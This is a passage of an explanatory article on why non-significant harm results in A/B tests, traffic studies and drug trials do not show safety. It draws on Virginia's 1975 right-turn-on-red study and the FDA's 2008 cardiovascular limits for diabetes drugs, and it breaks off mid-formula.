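# Reading non-significant harm metrics as evidence of safety in product launches

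## What a non-significant harm result does and does not show

Software companies often test a change on a random part of their users before releasing it to everyone. Most of the metrics they collect measure benefits, but some count harms, such as crashes, failed payments and messages sent by accident. Sometimes a harm count is higher with the change, but not by enough for a statistical test to rule out chance. The team then reports "no significant increase in harm" and launches the change as safe. Whether that conclusion is sound depends on how large a harm the test could have detected, and small tests can detect only very large ones. Medical statisticians have complained for decades about treating non-significant results as evidence of safety, and people have made the same mistake in traffic law and toxicology.

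An A/B test is the software industry's name for a randomised controlled experiment. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) describes the simplest design, in which users are randomly assigned either to a control group that keeps the existing product or to a treatment group that gets the product with the change. Because the assignment is random, any later difference between the groups comes from either the change or chance, and analysts use statistics to estimate how much of it chance could explain.

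Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017) report in *A Dirty Dozen* that most teams at Microsoft compute hundreds of metrics per test and base the launch decision on a handful. The rest include guardrail metrics, which a change is not meant to improve but must not worsen beyond some limit. Page load time is a common example, and harm metrics are usually guardrail metrics too.

### An assistant that stops asking

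Suppose a company offers an AI assistant that can send messages, move files and place orders, but must ask the user to confirm each action. Users find the confirmations tiresome, so the company wants to remove them. It assigns 50,000 users to a control arm, where the assistant still asks, and 50,000 to a treatment arm, where it acts without asking. The harm metric is the share of users who suffer at least one serious unwanted action during the test, such as a deleted folder or an order they didn't want. By the end of the test, 10 users in the control arm and 16 in the treatment arm have suffered such an action.

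Those are rates of 2 and 3.2 per 10,000 users. Dividing one by the other gives the risk ratio:

$$RR = \frac{16/50{,}000}{10/50{,}000} = 1.6$$

Harm was 60 per cent more common where the assistant did not ask. To judge whether chance could have produced the gap, the analyst starts from the null hypothesis that dropping the question has no effect on the rate of unwanted actions. If that is true, each of the 26 affected users was equally likely to be in either arm, and a 16–10 split is as likely as getting 16 heads in 26 tosses of a fair coin.

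The p-value puts a number on this. It is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, on the assumption that the null hypothesis is true. When events are rare, the natural logarithm of the risk ratio varies from one test to the next roughly along a bell curve, and its standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) depends almost entirely on the two event counts:

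$$SE \approx \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{16}+\tfrac{1}{10}} = 0.403$$

The logarithm of 1.6 is 0.470, which is 0.470/0.403 = 1.17 standard errors from zero, the value for no effect. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 24 per cent of the time, so p is about 0.24. (An exact count of the coin tosses gives 0.33, but the difference doesn't affect anything below.) By convention a result is significant if p is below 0.05, so this one is non-significant.

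The 50,000 no longer appears in the standard error. The company has a hundred thousand users but only 26 data points for this question.

The same two numbers give the 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of risk ratios that the data do not reject at the 5 per cent level:

$$e^{\,0.470 \,\pm\, 1.96 \times 0.403} \;=\; 0.73 \text{ to } 3.5$$

So the result is compatible with a change that cuts serious unwanted actions by a quarter, and also with one that more than triples them. Suppose the company launches to ten million users. At the old assistant's rate of 2 per 10,000, 2,000 people would be harmed over a period as long as the test. For the new assistant, the interval runs from about 1,500 to 7,000 people.

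A significance test can give a false alarm, which is a significant result when the change does nothing (a type I error), or miss a real effect (a type II error). The 0.05 threshold limits the false alarm rate to 5 per cent. To limit the miss rate, experimenters have to choose an effect size worth detecting and collect enough data to detect it. Power is the probability of a significant result when an effect of that size is real. Kohavi and Longbotham give 80 per cent as a common target, which means that a test that meets it still misses one in five real effects of that size.

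Suppose the company would badly want to know if dropping the question doubled the harm. With a true doubling, the expected counts are 10 and 20. The logarithm of 2 is 0.693, and the standard error for those counts is $\sqrt{1/10+1/20}=0.387$, so the average result would be 1.79 standard errors from zero. Significance requires 1.96, which means the result must be at least 0.17 standard errors above its average. The chance of that, which is the test's power, is about 43 per cent, so a test of this size is more likely to miss a true doubling than to detect it.

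*Statistics Done Wrong* (Reinhart, 2015) gives a more everyday example of the same thing. A coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time is badly rigged, but 100 flips give only about a 50 per cent chance of detecting the bias. With 1,000 flips, it is easy to detect.

Power also differs between metrics within one test. Kohavi and Longbotham note that a two-week test on 100,000 users might detect a 1 per cent change in one metric and only a 3 per cent change in another. The gap is far wider for rare harms. If half of all users normally complete some task with the assistant, the company's test has 80 per cent power to detect a move from 50 to 50.9 per cent. For serious unwanted actions, it has the same power only if the rate rises 2.8-fold. A test sized for the benefit a team hopes to show will therefore usually be far too small for a guardrail metric to detect the harm.

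### From "we did not detect harm" to "there is no harm"

The error is to conclude "there is no harm," a claim about the product, from "we did not detect harm," which describes only the result of a test. The company with 10 and 16 events can truthfully report that it did not detect harm, but it has almost no grounds for saying there is none.

The usual reference for this point is a short note in the *British Medical Journal* by Altman and Bland (1995), *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, though the saying is older. Altman and Bland objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when the difference between treatments was non-significant, as though the trial had shown the treatments to be equal. Their worst example compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection that seals off bleeding veins. The investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they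 enrolled 100. That left a 5 per cent chance of a significant result if the difference they cared about was real, which is no higher than the chance of a false positive if the treatments were identical. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. Many other trials were also too small. Altman and Bland cite a survey of 71 trials with p above 0.1, published in 1978–79, in which only 30 per cent were large enough to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting even a 50 per cent difference.

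Those trials were mostly looking for benefit, where the error delays a good treatment, but when the outcome is harm, the same error puts a bad one into use. Schmidt (2025) discusses a trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban in *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis*. In one subgroup, the hazard ratio for dangerous bleeding (a risk ratio that also accounts for timing) was 0.86, with an interval from 0.40 to 1.87. The investigators reported "no increase in intracranial or fatal bleeding", although their data could not exclude an increase of 87 per cent.

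Software teams also read non-significant results as evidence of no change. Dmitriev and colleagues include "assuming underpowered metrics had no change" among twelve common mistakes at Microsoft. In a test on the MSN.com home page, page views per user rose by a non-significant 0.5 per cent, a change that matters commercially on a site that size. The confidence interval extended about 5 per cent either way. The test had 80 per cent power only for changes of 7.8 per cent or more, so the result gave no reason to think that page views had stayed the same.

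A large p-value can come from a precise measurement of a tiny effect or an imprecise measurement of an effect of any size. Schmidt compares two results, both with p = 0.71. One is a ratio of 0.86 with an interval from 0.39 to 1.91, and the other is a ratio of 1.00 with an interval from 0.99 to 1.01. The second is good evidence that any effect is tiny, while the first is hardly evidence of anything.

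A p-value of 0.24 means that, if the assistant had no effect on harm, data at least this extreme would occur 24 per cent of the time. It is not the probability that the assistant is harmless, or that the extra harm was a fluke. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, found this confusion in the documentation of commercial testing software and in several books on A/B testing. Calculating the probability of no effect given the data requires a prior, a view of how likely harm was before the test began.

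However, absence of evidence is evidence of absence when the test would probably have detected the harm if it existed. In the example, a non-significant result would occur 95 per cent of the time if dropping the question had no effect, and 57 per cent of the time if it doubled the harm. The company's non-significant result therefore favours "no effect" over "doubling" by only about 1.7 to 1, and taking the observed ratio of 1.6 into account removes even that weak support. A test ten times as large, with 500,000 users per arm, would have more than 99.9 per cent power to detect a doubling, so a non-significant result would almost rule one out. It would not rule out an increase of 10 per cent.

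Calculating power after a test can mislead if analysts use the effect they observed. The 43 per cent above is instead the power to detect a doubling, an effect chosen because it would matter. Schmidt shows that power based on the observed effect is only the p-value in another form and adds no information. Once the data are in, Schmidt would drop power altogether and check whether the confidence interval still contains harms that matter. For the company's test, the power against a doubling and the confidence interval support the same conclusion, since the power is low and 2 is well inside the interval.

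### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Suppose the company had first run a small pilot with 1,000 users and seen no serious unwanted actions. The standard error formula can't be used here because it would divide by zero, but the rule of three still gives an upper bound on the risk. After zero events in $n$ independent trials, the 95 per cent upper bound is about $3/n$.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, set out the reasoning for surgeons. If each trial carries a risk $r$, the chance of getting through $n$ of them without an event is $(1-r)^n$. The largest risk still compatible with a clean record, at the 5 per cent level, is the one that solves

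$$(1-r)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-r) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$. For small $r$, the left side is close to $-nr$, so $r \approx 3/n$. The approximation is good above about 30 trials. Eypasch and colleagues applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper bound ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series.

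For the pilot, the bound is 3 in 1,000, or 30 per 10,000, which is fifteen times the rate in the control arm. To show with the same confidence that the new assistant's rate is no higher than 2 per 10,000, the company would need 15,000 users with no events. The bound also assumes that the observations are independent. If the assistant performs 1,000 actions for ten people, the absence of events is much weaker evidence about an eleventh person than $n = 1{,}000$ suggests.

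The bound is a worst case, so it makes a poor best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, revisit a textbook example in which a new X-ray contrast agent caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives a bound of 1.8 per cent, twelve times the known 0.15 per cent risk of the old agent. Using a prior centred on the old agent's risk, they calculated a 95 per cent bound of 0.11 per cent. Their objection to the rule of three is fair when there is solid prior knowledge about the new product. But most of the reassurance in this example came from the prior. At the old agent's rate, the expected number of reactions in 167 patients was 0.25, so no reactions was the most likely result whether the new agent was better, the same or somewhat worse.

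### Proof of hazard and proof of safety

So far the null hypothesis has been "no effect", the default in most software. Under that null hypothesis, the product counts as safe until the data show a hazard. The alternative is to assume the product is unacceptably harmful until the data show otherwise. Toxicologists call the first approach proof of hazard and the second proof of safety. Hothorn (2014), in *Statistical evaluation of toxicological bioassays*, points out that the purpose of these laboratory studies is to show that a substance is harmless, and calls proof of hazard inadequate for that purpose, though toxicologists almost always use it.

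In product testing, proof of hazard takes the form of an inferiority test, which blocks a launch only if harm is significantly worse. Proof of safety takes the form of a non-inferiority test, which permits a launch only if the data exclude a worsening larger than a margin fixed in advance. *Multiple testing* (2026) gives the formal version for outcomes where higher is better: the null hypothesis is that the new treatment falls short of the old by at least the margin, and rejecting it is evidence that the new one is good enough. For a harm rate and a margin $M$ on the risk ratio, this becomes

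$$H_0: RR \geq M \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: RR < M$$

In this example, the company sets $M = 2$, a generous margin for deleted folders. The table shows both tests applied to the same experiment, using the 95 per cent interval. The last two rows give the chance that an experiment of this size ends in a launch.

| | Inferiority test | Non-inferiority test, margin 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | The change does not raise harm | The change at least doubles harm |
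| Launch if | Lower end of the interval is not above 1 | Upper end of the interval is below 2 |
| Result with 10 and 16 events | 0.73, so launch | 3.5, so hold back |
| Chance of launch if the change has no effect on harm | 97.5% | about 34% |
| Chance of launch if the change doubles harm | about 57% | 2.5% |

The same 26 events lead to opposite decisions. When the data are too weak to reject either null hypothesis, the company's choice of null in effect determines the decision. A harmful product is also more likely to pass the inferiority test when the team collects less data. With 5,000 users per arm instead of 50,000, the test would miss a true doubling of harm more than nine times in ten.

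But the fourth row shows that, with this little data, the non-inferiority test holds back a harmless change about two times in three. Only more events can improve both of the last two rows at once. The US drug regulator later required makers of diabetes drugs to calculate how many events a given margin needs. Whether the extra safety is worth the wait depends on the consequences of launching a harmful change and of holding back a harmless one, which neither test takes into account.

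Altman and Bland saw that the sensible default when evidence is lacking depends on the question. They wrote that it is usually reasonable to refuse a new treatment until there is positive evidence for it, but they doubted that a lack of evidence of harm could justify doing nothing where public health is at stake. A feature launch has elements of both cases. The team is proposing something new, as a drug maker does, but the feature passes the inferiority test on the harm metric unless there is significant evidence of harm.

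The two tests can also disagree in the other direction. Schmidt imagines a drug with a bleeding ratio of 1.15, an interval from 1.06 to 1.24 and a margin of 1.25. The drug is significantly worse than a placebo and also passes the non-inferiority test. Both results can hold because a large study can show that a harm is real but small. Whether to accept that harm is then a judgement about the drug's benefits. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) recommends running both tests on guardrail metrics, because the inferiority test offers some protection when a margin is too wide. No formula gives the right margin. Mayo (1985) notes that when an advisory committee to the US Food and Drug Administration judged drugs "safe" by weighing benefit against risk, people went on to argue about what "no proof of unsafety" meant. Setting a margin at least makes the company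 state, before it sees the data, how much harm it would accept.

Proof of safety also has a weakness, which Senn (1993) stated as a paradox. The only proof that a trial could detect a difference is that it detected one, so a finding that two treatments are equivalent does not show that the trial could have detected a difference between them. Suppose, for example, that the company counts unwanted actions with an automatic classifier that wrongly flags 1,000 users in each arm. The counts become 1,010 and 1,016, the risk ratio falls to 1.01, and the interval shrinks to between 0.92 and 1.10. The assistant now easily passes the non-inferiority test, even though the same 16 people lost their folders.

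## Virginia's right-turn-on-red study of 1975

Since January 1977, Virginia has let drivers turn right at a red light after stopping, unless a sign forbids it, as every American state now does. It changed its law after a study in which crashes became more frequent where drivers could turn on red, though the increase wasn't statistically significant. Officials told the governor they saw no significant hazard. The study couldn't support that assurance, because it covered too few crashes and most of those it counted were irrelevant to the risk of turning on red.

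### A rule to save fuel

California has allowed right turns on red since 1937, and by default since 1947, but most eastern states that adopted the practice allowed it only where a sign gave permission. Virginia chose this narrower rule in 1972. Three years later, only 8.6 per cent of the approaches to the state's traffic lights had permissive signs, according to *Right Turn on Red* (Parker, Jordan and colleagues, 1976). States that allowed the turn by default generally permitted it at 80 to 90 per cent of approaches.

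The broader rule appealed to legislators because cars that turn on red spend less time idling. Streetsblog NYC's *It's Time for Cities to Rethink Right Turns on Red* (2018) traces its national spread to the OPEC oil embargo and to a 1975 energy law that required states to allow the turn if they wanted certain federal funds. Virginia's legislature had already asked its highway and safety officials, in February 1975, whether to keep, drop or amend the state's rule. The researchers, who had six months to answer, timed drivers at 15 approaches before and after signs went up. They found an average saving of 14 seconds per delayed right-turning vehicle and projected that the broader rule would save over three million gallons of fuel a year.

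In a survey of Virginia's traffic engineers, 64 per cent wanted to keep the narrower rule and 9 per cent preferred the broader one. Many thought the broader rule would require prohibition signs at most intersections to keep them safe. Parker and colleagues also telephoned 16 engineers in states that had already switched. Fifteen of them supported the broader rule, and five volunteered that they had opposed it until they saw it working. Their experience is real evidence that the broader rule did not make intersections dramatically more dangerous, but they probably would not have noticed a 5 per cent rise in crashes across a city.

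### The crashes at twenty intersections

For the crash study, Parker and colleagues chose 20 intersections where permissive signs had gone up by June 1973, and compared crashes in the year before each sign went up with crashes in the year after. They left out places where the speed limit, the road or the signal phases had changed, and they read the police report on every crash within 150 feet. Nobody died in either year. The table gives their counts, with ratios and intervals calculated using the formula from the assistant example.

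| | Year before | Year after | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 308 | 337 | 1.09 | 0.94 to 1.28 |
| Crashes with an injury | 43 | 60 | 1.40 | 0.94 to 2.06 |
| Crashes with property damage only | 265 | 277 | 1.05 | 0.88 to 1.24 |

People who retell the study cite different figures. Reinhart gives the total crashes, 308 and 337, while Ezra Hauer, a traffic-safety engineer at the University of Toronto, gives the injury crashes, 43 and 60. These figures are consistent, since the totals include the injury crashes. The numbers of people injured, 69 and 72, are sometimes misreported as counts of damage-only crashes.

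Traffic at the 20 intersections also grew by about 5 per cent. Adjusting for that lowers the ratio to 1.04 for all crashes (interval 0.89 to 1.21) and 1.33 for injury crashes (interval 0.90 to 1.96). Parker and colleagues compared the crash rates, found no statistically significant difference, and concluded that the signs had not led to more crashes.

With this many crashes, the comparison had 80 per cent power only to detect a rise of at least about 24 per cent in all crashes, or about 70 per cent in injury crashes. If the signs had raised injury crashes by 40 per cent, the study would have missed the increase about six times in ten. The researchers checked their sample size for the benefit but not for crashes. They calculated that they needed 13 approaches to estimate the average delay to within 20 per cent, and they had 15.

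Parker and colleagues also had more direct evidence from the police reports. They identified ten crashes in the second year that would not have happened without the driver's attempt to turn on red, and five more that might not have. These made up 3 to 4 per cent of the year's total. They considered whether the broader rule would therefore raise crashes across the state by 3 to 4 per cent, but rejected the idea because total crashes had not changed significantly. However, a study of this size had only about a 7 per cent chance of detecting a 4 per cent rise, so the lack of a significant change was no reason to discount the ten crashes.

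The police reports also weaken the case against the rule. None of the ten crashes that definitely involved a turn on red hurt anyone, and only two of the 60 injury crashes might have involved one. So most of the rise in injury crashes from 43 to 60, which critics like to quote, probably had another cause or was due to chance. The study had no comparison group of intersections without signs, so nobody can tell which. The injury counts are therefore poor evidence of either danger or safety.

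The choice of intersections made it even harder to draw conclusions about the whole state. Engineers had put the first signs where turning on red looked safest, typically at places with few right turns and few pedestrians. The crash table lists only three pedestrian crashes. Parker and colleagues argued that this bias was under control because it affected both years equally. That holds for comparing the two years, but not for predicting the effect of extending the rule from 8.6 per cent of approaches to about 80 per cent, as the state was about to do. The researchers warned readers to apply the results only to similar intersections, but wrote in their abstract that they expected no increase in crashes under the broader rule.

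### From "not significant" to "no significant hazard"

The covering letter to the governor left out the warning. In it, Douglas Fugate, who ran the state's highway department, and John Hanna, who ran its Highway Safety Division, wrote that they could discern "no significant hazard to motorists or pedestrians" from the broader rule. "Significant" is a statistical term in the crash analysis but means "large enough to matter" in a letter to a governor, and the study had not shown that the hazard was too small to matter. The letter gave no crash counts that might have led a reader to question its conclusion.

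Parker and colleagues also treated non-significant results differently depending on their direction. Besides crashes, they counted "traffic conflicts", in which an observer sees a driver brake or swerve to avoid a collision. Conflicts fell from 171 to 148 after the signs went up. By the rough formula, p is about 0.20 for that fall and about 0.10 for the rise in injury crashes. Yet in the abstract, they described conflicts as "actually reduced" and the rise in crashes as "no significant increase". They also suggested that the rule merely replaced rear-end crashes with crashes at an angle, based on changes that were themselves non-significant.

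The researchers included crashes in their cost-benefit table. They took the $2,419 of damage from the ten definite crashes and scaled it up to every approach in the state where drivers would be able to turn on red, which gave $437,839 a year. They subtracted this sum as a precaution, while maintaining that total crash costs would not rise. The benefits were $1.7 million a year in fuel and $9.4 million in drivers' time, valued at the minimum wage. Time therefore made up 85 per cent of the benefit, although the measure was meant to save fuel. The table included no cost for injuries, because the two injury crashes that might have involved a turn on red did not count as definite. Scaling them up in the same way would have given about 360 injury crashes a year.

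### Small studies read one at a time

Parker and colleagues knew that a single small study proves little, so they also reviewed seven earlier ones. By their own standards, most of these were inconclusive, but they argued that the studies were stronger evidence as a group because all but one had reached similar conclusions.

Agreement of this kind is weaker evidence than it seems. If a rule raises crashes and each of seven studies has a one-in-ten chance of detecting the rise, then about 85 per cent of the time no more than one of them will find a significant increase. Readers need to combine the estimates, and in the earlier studies these pointed in different directions. Two studies in Indiana found more injury crashes but fewer crashes overall, the crash rate in Oklahoma fell by 4.7 per cent, and crashes at four intersections in Fort Lauderdale rose by 21 per cent. Three others had no "before"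 period.

Hauer (1982), in *Reflections on methods of statistical inference in research*, argued that knowledge of road safety builds up gradually from "small, noisy and diverse experiments" and that statistical methods should suit such evidence. Right turn on red later became one of the main examples in Hauer's critique of significance testing. Hauer (2004), in *The harm done by tests of significance*, objected to testing each study separately, as if nothing were known beforehand, and likened it to firing lead shot at a battleship.

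To show what this habit hides, Hauer lists other studies of the rule, with the number of crashes expected without it and the number counted under it. The table below combines four of them with the Virginia study. The intervals are rough because they treat each expected number as an ordinary count.

| | Expected without the rule | Counted with the rule | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
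| Virginia | 308 | 337 | 1.09 | 0.94 to 1.28 |
| Study A | 19 | 24 | 1.26 | 0.69 to 2.31 |
| Study B | 287 | 313 | 1.09 | 0.93 to 1.28 |
| Study C | 74 | 92 | 1.24 | 0.92 to 1.69 |
| Study D | 81 | 87 | 1.07 | 0.79 to 1.45 |
| All five | 769 | 853 | 1.11 | 1.01 to 1.22 |

Every study found more crashes than expected, though none of the increases was statistically significant on its own. Together, the studies suggest a rise of about 11 per cent, with an interval that just excludes no effect.

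I would not lean on that last part.

Allowing for the extra traffic in Virginia only slightly lowers the combined ratio, to 1.09, but the bottom of the interval falls to 0.99, so the result is no longer significant. Hauer also chose these studies to make a point, and adding the ones from Indiana and Oklahoma would lower the ratio. Even so, a legislator would learn more from "probably somewhat more crashes, perhaps 10 per cent more" than from five separate reports of no significant difference.

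Harshman (2004), in *Significance Testing Cuts Both Ways*, supported Hauer with examples from psychology and proposed that a claim of "no difference" should meet the same 5 per cent standard as a claim of difference. In practice, that means testing against a margin, as a non-inferiority test does. Virginia's rule would have passed such a test on injury crashes only if the state had been willing to tolerate about a doubling (a margin of about 2).

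### Counting the crashes that the rule could change

Larger samples would not have helped much as long as researchers counted every crash. Most crashes at an intersection have nothing to do with right turns, and they obscure the few that do, much as the false alarms obscured the deleted folders in the assistant example.

*The Effect of Right-Turn-On-Red on Pedestrian and Bicyclist Accidents* (Preusser, Leaf and colleagues, 1981), a study for the federal government, used a narrower count, covering only pedestrians and cyclists struck by a vehicle turning right at a traffic light. State computer files did not show whether the light was red, so the count included turns on green, but right-turn crashes were the ones the rule was most likely to affect. The team processed 123,530 pedestrian and 64,296 cyclist crash records from Ohio, Wisconsin, New York State outside New York City, New Orleans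 (pedestrians only) and Los Angeles, which had used the broader rule since 1947 and served as a long-run comparison.

The other four places had adopted the broader rule on three different dates between 1975 and 1977. For each, the researchers used Box–Jenkins time-series analysis, which separates seasonal swings and trends in the monthly counts from any change that coincides with the new law. A model in which the counts rose suddenly when the law took effect and stayed higher until the end of the data fitted every series adequately, and it was the best fit for nearly all of them.

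Pedestrian crashes with right-turning vehicles rose by 43 per cent in New York State, 57 per cent in Ohio, 82 per cent in New Orleans and 107 per cent in Wisconsin. For cyclists, the increases were 72 per cent in Wisconsin, 80 per cent in Ohio and 82 per cent in New York State. All of these increases were statistically significant. Preusser and colleagues give the range for cyclists as 72 to 123 per cent, but the 123 per cent figure comes from a simpler before-and-after comparison in Ohio.

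The comparisons within New York make it hard to attribute the increase in crashes to anything but the law. In New York City, where the turn remained illegal, crashes with right-turning vehicles rose by 13 per cent for both pedestrians and cyclists. In the suburbs just outside, they rose by 61 per cent for pedestrians and 125 per cent for cyclists. Elsewhere in the state, crashes with left-turning vehicles hardly changed. The police reports also suggested how the crashes happened. Drivers waiting to turn right look left for a gap in the traffic, and 67 per cent of the pedestrians and 75 per cent of the cyclists they hit came from the right.

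These large percentages apply to a small part of the total. Crashes in which the driver turned on red were 1 to 3 per cent of all pedestrian and cyclist crashes in the places studied. In New York State, the increase added perhaps 1 per cent to the total. An analyst would need about 160,000 crashes before the change and as many after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 1 per cent rise. Preusser and colleagues describe a 1979 study by the association of state highway officials that shows the same problem. It found no overall increase in crashes at traffic lights, but a 37 per cent increase in those involving right-turning vehicles.

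Later reviews also found increases in crashes, but they show that the size of the increase is uncertain. Zador (1984), in *Right-Turn-on-Red Laws and Motor Vehicle Crashes*, pooled the literature and estimated that right-turn crashes rose by 23 per cent overall, 60 per cent for pedestrians and 100 per cent for cyclists. CMF Clearinghouse's *Permit right-turn-on-red*, an entry in a federal database of road-safety estimates, lists one of the 1981 team's pedestrian ratios as 2.07 but raises its standard error from 0.23 to 0.51, which widens the confidence interval to about 1.1 to 3.1. For another of the team's ratios, 1.81, the adjusted interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

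### Whether the law was still worth having

Defenders of right turn on red can accept everything Hauer says about the statistics and still argue that the law is sound because the total harm is small. NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, reviewed the question for Congress in 1994 and repeated the earlier estimates of 23, 60 and 100 per cent, cautioning that they rested on small numbers. Federal records showed about 84 fatal crashes a year that might have involved a turn on red, but did not record the colour of the light. Smart Cities Dive reports that the agency concluded the true figure was between zero and 84, perhaps closer to zero.

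Virginia's own follow-up was also reassuring. Parker (1978), in *The Impact of General Permissive Right and Left Turn on Red Legislation*, estimated that the new law saved 3.6 million gallons of fuel in 1977 and reported 75 right-turn-on-red crashes statewide that year, most with only minor damage. The 1975 cost-benefit table had implied about 1,800 such crashes. Either the original 20 intersections were far from typical or the statewide count missed many crashes, but the 1975 cost estimate clearly did not understate the number of crashes.

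A legislator who knew all this could reasonably have voted for the law, accepting some additional crashes, most of them minor, to save fuel and time. Another could have voted against it because drivers would get most of the benefit while pedestrians and cyclists would bear much of the harm. Preusser and colleagues took no side, and said that an overall judgement would also have to cover crashes between vehicles, travel time and energy. In their letter, the officials told the governor that there was no significant hazard to weigh, which hid this choice.

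The balance may also have changed since the 1970s. *Right Turn on Red*, published by the Mineta Transportation Institute at San José State University in December 2024, examined right-turn collisions at Californian traffic lights from 2011 to 2022. According to InTransition's *Study Questions Benefits of Right Turn on Red*, the researchers judged the turn generally unsafe for pedestrians, cyclists and drivers, and only "marginally beneficial" in reducing emissions in some settings. In Los Angeles, collisions with pedestrians and cyclists were most common near public transport stops and in commercial areas with large car parks and fairly heavy cross-traffic. Virginia, by contrast, had tested its rule mainly at quiet intersections where few people walked.

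## The US drug regulator's limits on heart risk from diabetes drugs, 2008 to 2020

In December 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began requiring companies to show, before selling a new drug for type 2 diabetes, that it did not raise the risk of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths beyond a stated limit. The rule applied even if the drug's trials had shown no sign of a problem, whereas Virginia had changed its traffic law because nobody had shown a significant hazard. The FDA kept the rule for eleven years. The first eight trials under it enrolled more than 70,000 patients. None found the harm the agency was worried about, but three found other harms that no limit covered.

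### Approval on blood sugar

Type 2 diabetes leaves too much glucose in the blood, which over the years damages the small vessels of the eyes, kidneys and nerves. The FDA approved diabetes drugs, as it still does, based on their effect on haemoglobin A1c (HbA1c), a blood measurement that reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months. HbA1c is a surrogate, a quick measurement used in place of an outcome that takes years to appear. Large trials had shown that lowering HbA1c protects the small vessels. But most people with diabetes die of cardiovascular disease, and nobody had shown convincingly that lowering HbA1c protects the heart.

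A trial needs only three to six months to show an effect on HbA1c. Few people have heart attacks in that time, particularly when the company recruits patients in their fifties and excludes those with heart disease. The FDA (2018) later counted 40, 38 and 18 cardiovascular events in the original applications for saxagliptin, liraglutide and alogliptin, respectively. If 18 events split evenly between two equal arms, the 95 per cent interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.4 to 2.5.

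The early saxagliptin data suggested that the drug might even lower heart risk. According to FDA slides published with Chong's *Introductory Remarks* (2018), 23 of 3,356 patients on the drug had a cardiovascular event, against 17 of 1,251 in the comparison groups, for an odds ratio of 0.52 (close to a risk ratio when events are rare). In a later trial with thirty times as many events, the ratio was 1.00.

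Studies had linked diabetes drugs to heart risk before 2008. In 1970 a university research group reported that patients on tolbutamide died of cardiovascular causes about two and a half times as often as patients on diet alone. A 2005 analysis pooled five trials of muraglitazar, a drug that was then awaiting approval and never reached the US market. It found deaths, heart attacks or strokes in 35 of 2,374 patients on the drug and 9 of 1,351 controls, a risk ratio of 2.23 (confidence interval 1.07 to 4.66). Each of the three outcomes was more than twice as common with muraglitazar, but none of the increases was statistically significant on its own.

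Rosiglitazone became one of the most widely prescribed diabetes drugs. In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen of the Cleveland Clinic and Kathy Wolski combined 42 of its trials. They found an odds ratio of 1.43 for heart attacks (confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98) and 1.64 for cardiovascular deaths (0.98 to 2.74), as Lebovitz (2019) recounts in *Thiazolidinediones*. The interval for heart attacks is about as wide as one from a single trial with two equal arms and 144 heart attacks. Spread over 42 trials, that is an average of three or four each, too few for most of the trials to reveal the pattern alone.

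Researchers still disagree about whether rosiglitazone causes heart attacks. In July 2007 the FDA's advisers voted 20 to 3 that it raised cardiovascular risk, but 22 to 1 to keep it on the market. RECORD, a long trial that European regulators had requested, later found no difference in cardiovascular events or deaths. Lebovitz thinks regulators greatly exaggerated the danger. *Current perspectives on cardiovascular outcome trials in diabetes* (Schnell, Rydén and colleagues, 2016) interprets RECORD as inconclusive on heart attacks but as showing an excess of heart failure. Either way, doctors had prescribed the drug for years without the data to settle the question.

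In 2008 the ACCORD trial then cast doubt on lower blood sugar as a surrogate for longer survival. The trial compared intensive glucose lowering with standard treatment, and 257 patients died in the intensive group against 203 in the standard group (hazard ratio 1.22, confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46).

### The two limits

The FDA's advisers met again in July 2008. Most wanted a fuller and more standardised check on cardiovascular risk, and most thought it reasonable to require an upper bound between 1.2 and 1.4 on the hazard ratio. The agency issued its guidance, *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), that December. Companies may depart from such guidance if they can satisfy the law in another way.

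The FDA asked companies to recruit older and sicker patients, including some with kidney damage, and to expect trials of two years or more, so that there would be enough cardiovascular events to estimate the risk. An independent committee had to review every suspected heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death without knowing which treatment the patient had received. The company then calculated the risk ratio and its 95 per cent confidence interval, from one large trial or from several combined. The upper end of that interval determined the next step.

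| Upper end of the interval before approval | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or higher | The company must collect more data before it applies |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | The FDA may approve the drug, but the company must generally run a further trial to bring the upper end below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | The FDA may approve the drug, generally without a further heart trial |

In both lower rows, the drug's benefits also had to outweigh its risks overall. In 2007, Congress had given the FDA the power to require trials after approval. In its standard letter to companies, the agency explained that it was using this power because the available data had "not definitively excluded the potential for this serious risk".

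The FDA also warned that an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper bound was below 1.8. A trial needs about 460 events or more to produce this result, and the lower bound is then 1.25 or higher. Like the drug in Schmidt's bleeding example, such a drug would pass the non-inferiority test but fail the inferiority test, and the FDA in effect wanted drugs to pass both.

### How many events a limit requires

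A limit on the upper end of an interval fixes how much evidence a company has to collect. Suppose that a trial has two equal arms, that it records $d$ events in all, and that the drug has no effect on the heart. Each arm then has about $d/2$ events, and the formula from the assistant example gives the standard error of the log risk ratio:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d/2}+\frac{1}{d/2}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{d}}$$

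The drug meets a margin $M$ if the upper end of the interval lies below it. On the log scale, that means

$$\ln RR + z_a \, SE < \ln M$$

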